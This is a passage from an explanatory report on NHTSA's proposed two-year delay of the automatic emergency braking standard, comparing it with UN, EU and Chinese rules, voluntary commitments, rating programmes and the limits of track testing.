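On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032 (docket NHTSA-2026-2476). Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement cites preliminary tests in which model-year 2025 cars had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It does not state how many cars failed, at which speeds or by how much.

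These results do not necessarily contradict the rapid progress NHTSA described in 2024. A car can stop reliably from 70 km/h in daylight and still hit a stopped car when travelling at 80 km/h, or a pedestrian at night. The agency had already planned the delay in 2025, so the tests may have confirmed a decision made partly for other reasons. Sidley notes that NHTSA has also postponed other requirements it adopted under the previous administration.

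The proposal would clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add a way to check that a system detects its own malfunctions. Carmakers asked for a malfunction test in 2024, and NHTSA refused. The agency is also asking for data on false braking, about which neither side had good evidence in 2024. The public has 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

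Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer and health organisations, police and insurers, opposes the delay. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the original rule gave the industry more than five years and 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group also urges NHTSA not to weaken the tests. It contrasts the delay with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of self-driving vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

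The 90 percent figure shows that carmakers can install AEB, but not that the systems can pass the new tests. The comparison with self-driving vehicles has a similar weakness, because many of them carry several lidars and much larger computers than ordinary cars do.

The argument about avoidable deaths is stronger. NHTSA estimated when it issued the rule that the standard would save about 360 lives a year. If that is the annual saving once all cars comply, two model years of cars built to a lower standard would lead to up to about 720 avoidable deaths over the cars' lifetimes. The number would be smaller if carmakers improved their systems before the deadline, or if an early deadline led to much more false braking.

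### The voluntary commitment

The AEB systems that most American drivers now have came from a voluntary agreement. In 2016, IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to put AEB on at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. IIHS announced on 2 December 2026 that the companies had reached the final target, which covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), after Stellantis fitted AEB to all its heavier models.

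The agreement brought AEB to almost every new car years before any legal deadline, but its performance requirements were low and included no pedestrian test. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. At 8 m/s², slowing from 25 to 15 mph takes 5 m of braking, while a full stop from 80 km/h takes 31 m. A camera that can measure distance reliably only at short range could therefore meet the commitment and still fail FMVSS 127.

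The commitment also set no separate target for heavier models, so a company could leave AEB out of more than 5 percent of them if 95 percent of its whole range had it.

### International, European and Chinese rules

UN Regulation No. 152 is less demanding than FMVSS 127 but is already in force in many countries. The UN column in the comparison below uses the regulation's 2020 text.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation No. 152 |
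|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the system must act for a car ahead | 10–145 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Highest speed for a contact-free stop behind a stationary car, with no driver braking | 80 km/h | About 40 km/h |
| Light in pedestrian tests | 2,000 lux or more, and 0.2 lux or less | 2,000 lux or more |
| Failed runs | None allowed | Up to a tenth |
| False braking | Two track tests | Review of the maker's evidence |
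| Switch to turn the system off | Not allowed for AEB alone | Allowed, but AEB returns at the next start |

The UN regulation lets a passenger car travelling at 60 km/h hit a stationary one at up to 35 km/h. It includes no test in darkness. It covers more false-braking situations than the American rule does. The authority that approves the car reviews the maker's documents on how the system works and responds to faults. The review includes cases in which the system should not brake, such as a car ahead turning off at a junction. The results depend on how thorough the authority is, and buyers do not see them.

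The European Union uses this regulation to implement its General Safety Regulation of 2019. All new cars there have needed AEB for vehicles since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The European requirement is weaker than the American one and does not ensure that AEB works at night, but it already applies. The American requirement may not apply until 2031, and until it does, new cars in the United States are not legally required to have AEB.

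The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds almost no requirements for cars at present. It classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval, which describes a braking network. High-risk systems must be accurate and robust, and the Act expressly mentions inputs designed to make a model err. But these duties do not apply directly to vehicles, because vehicles have their own approval system. Instead, the European Commission must take the duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

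In 2025, China moved to replace GB/T 39901 of 2021, its recommended standard for automatic emergency braking in passenger cars, with a mandatory one that also applies to light goods vehicles. The new standard covers braking for pedestrians and riders of two-wheelers as well as for cars. As in Europe, carmakers need government approval before they sell a model, so a mandatory standard would become part of an existing check.

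### Consumer ratings

Rating programmes can change their tests faster than governments can change laws, and carmakers respond because buyers see the results. When IIHS introduced its new test in 2024, the share of cars that avoided the target rose more than fivefold in one model year. No American rule required AEB when IIHS began testing pedestrian detection in 2019 and later added tests at night.

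Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, tests automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in darkness, cyclists and motorcyclists. It asks manufacturers to predict how their cars will perform at many combinations of speed and position, then checks a sample of the predictions. This covers more cases than a laboratory could practically run, and manufacturers cannot know which ones will be checked. Since 2026, the programme has also varied some of the standard scenarios to see whether a car still performs well.

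The American government's programme, the New Car Assessment Program (US NCAP), has moved more slowly. NHTSA decided in late 2024 to add pedestrian braking and other driver-assistance functions from model year 2026. NHTSA (2025) later postponed the changes to model year 2027.

A carmaker can sell a car with a poor safety rating, and the buyers who care least about safety may be the most likely to choose it. A legal minimum protects people outside the car as well, including pedestrians, who have no say in which model the driver bought.

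### What a track test can establish

A track test checks the real car in a closed loop. The camera has to detect a physical target, the software has to decide in time, and the brakes have to stop the car. None of the proofs or simulations described earlier covers all of that. If a car stops from 80 km/h in front of a stationary target, its sensors, software and brakes can prevent that collision in those conditions.

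The tests cover few conditions, however, and manufacturers know them in advance. American law requires safety standards to be objective, so NHTSA has to publish the targets and procedures. The agency acknowledges that its tests are idealised and that no efficient test could include all the variation on real roads. Conditions on the test track form another narrow distribution P, which differs from the distribution Q that the car meets on the road.

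Test laboratories around the world use much the same target, a soft imitation of a small hatchback. Developers can photograph it from every angle and add the pictures to a network's training data. They may have no dishonest intent, since a carmaker has good reason to make sure that its car passes. The network may then recognise the target more reliably than it recognises real cars, and the test would overstate its performance.

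Testing across a range of speeds only partly limits this kind of tuning. NHTSA can test at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h and with any gap from 12 to 40 m, so a system cannot pass by working at one chosen speed. But the target's appearance hardly varies, and the adult mannequin wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Two of the three cars that Kidd and Spivey tested hit a mannequin with reflective strips on its clothes, and a car with that weakness could pass every pedestrian test in FMVSS 127.

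A few successful runs also prove little about reliability. By the formula for a clean record given earlier, five runs without contact are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. It would take about 300 clean runs to show a rate below 1 percent, and even that result would apply only to the tested target, speed and light. The two false-braking tests have the same limitation. They can reveal that a car brakes for steel plates, but not how often it brakes unnecessarily in 100,000 km.

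IIHS's results may mean that carmakers improved their systems for all traffic, or mainly for the test target. Crash records for the 2024 models should eventually help show which. A quicker check would be to repeat the test with unfamiliar targets, such as a van with a ladder on the back or a pedestrian in work clothes, without announcing them beforehand. IIHS has partly done this by adding a motorcycle and a semitrailer, though it announced both. A regulator could keep the targets secret and still publish its method for choosing them, which might satisfy the requirement for an objective standard.

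### Checks before and after a car goes on sale

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell a model without NHTSA's permission, but the agency can later test cars or ask for the evidence behind the certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes one such request. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the process and technical data Tesla had used to certify them. The case does not concern AEB, but the same procedure would apply to a braking system.

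Under the UN and European system, an approval authority has to accept the evidence before the first car goes on sale, which should catch some problems earlier. But the authority examines a few cars and a set of documents. To find a weakness like the one in SMIRK, the simulated braking system that missed many images of a construction worker, it would need the training data and detailed test results. The UN regulation does not require manufacturers to provide either.

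Software updates weaken both kinds of check, because a car can receive a new network after certification or approval. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for managing updates and to return to the authority if an update affects an approved function. The United States has no equivalent. A carmaker there has to report an update as a recall only if it corrects a safety defect or a failure to comply with a standard. Honda released an update in 2026 that changed when some cars slow down, and did not report it as a recall.

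Reports from public roads could reveal problems that no test anticipated. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems, and in May 2026 it asked for approval to keep collecting these reports, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026). Among driver-assistance systems, the requirement covers only those that control steering and speed together, so it excludes crashes in cars that have only AEB. False braking that causes no crash would not appear in these reports either.

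None of these regimes asks a manufacturer to measure how its network performs on inputs unlike the training data:

| Regime | Unfamiliar conditions | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Tests in darkness, and a warning when something blocks a sensor | Nothing |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | Review of false-braking scenarios | Nothing |
| UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity | Nothing | The maker's own assessment of threats |
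| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Robustness, once vehicle rules include it | Named, once vehicle rules include them |
| Euro NCAP | Some variation of the standard scenarios | Nothing |

The cybersecurity regulation comes closest to covering deliberate manipulation. It requires manufacturers to identify threats to the vehicle, reduce them and report to the authority at least once a year on the attacks they have detected. Its examples deal mainly with communications, software and data. A manufacturer could reasonably include a printed patch or a scratched lens cover in its assessment, but the regulation sets no test for either.

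Regulators could ask for more without prescribing a particular kind of network. Manufacturers could state which light conditions, weather and types of object their training data covers, and report distance errors separately for conditions the data does not cover. Approval authorities already review safety documents, so they could review this information too. In the United States, NHTSA could request it in an audit, although FMVSS 127 sets no limit for these errors.
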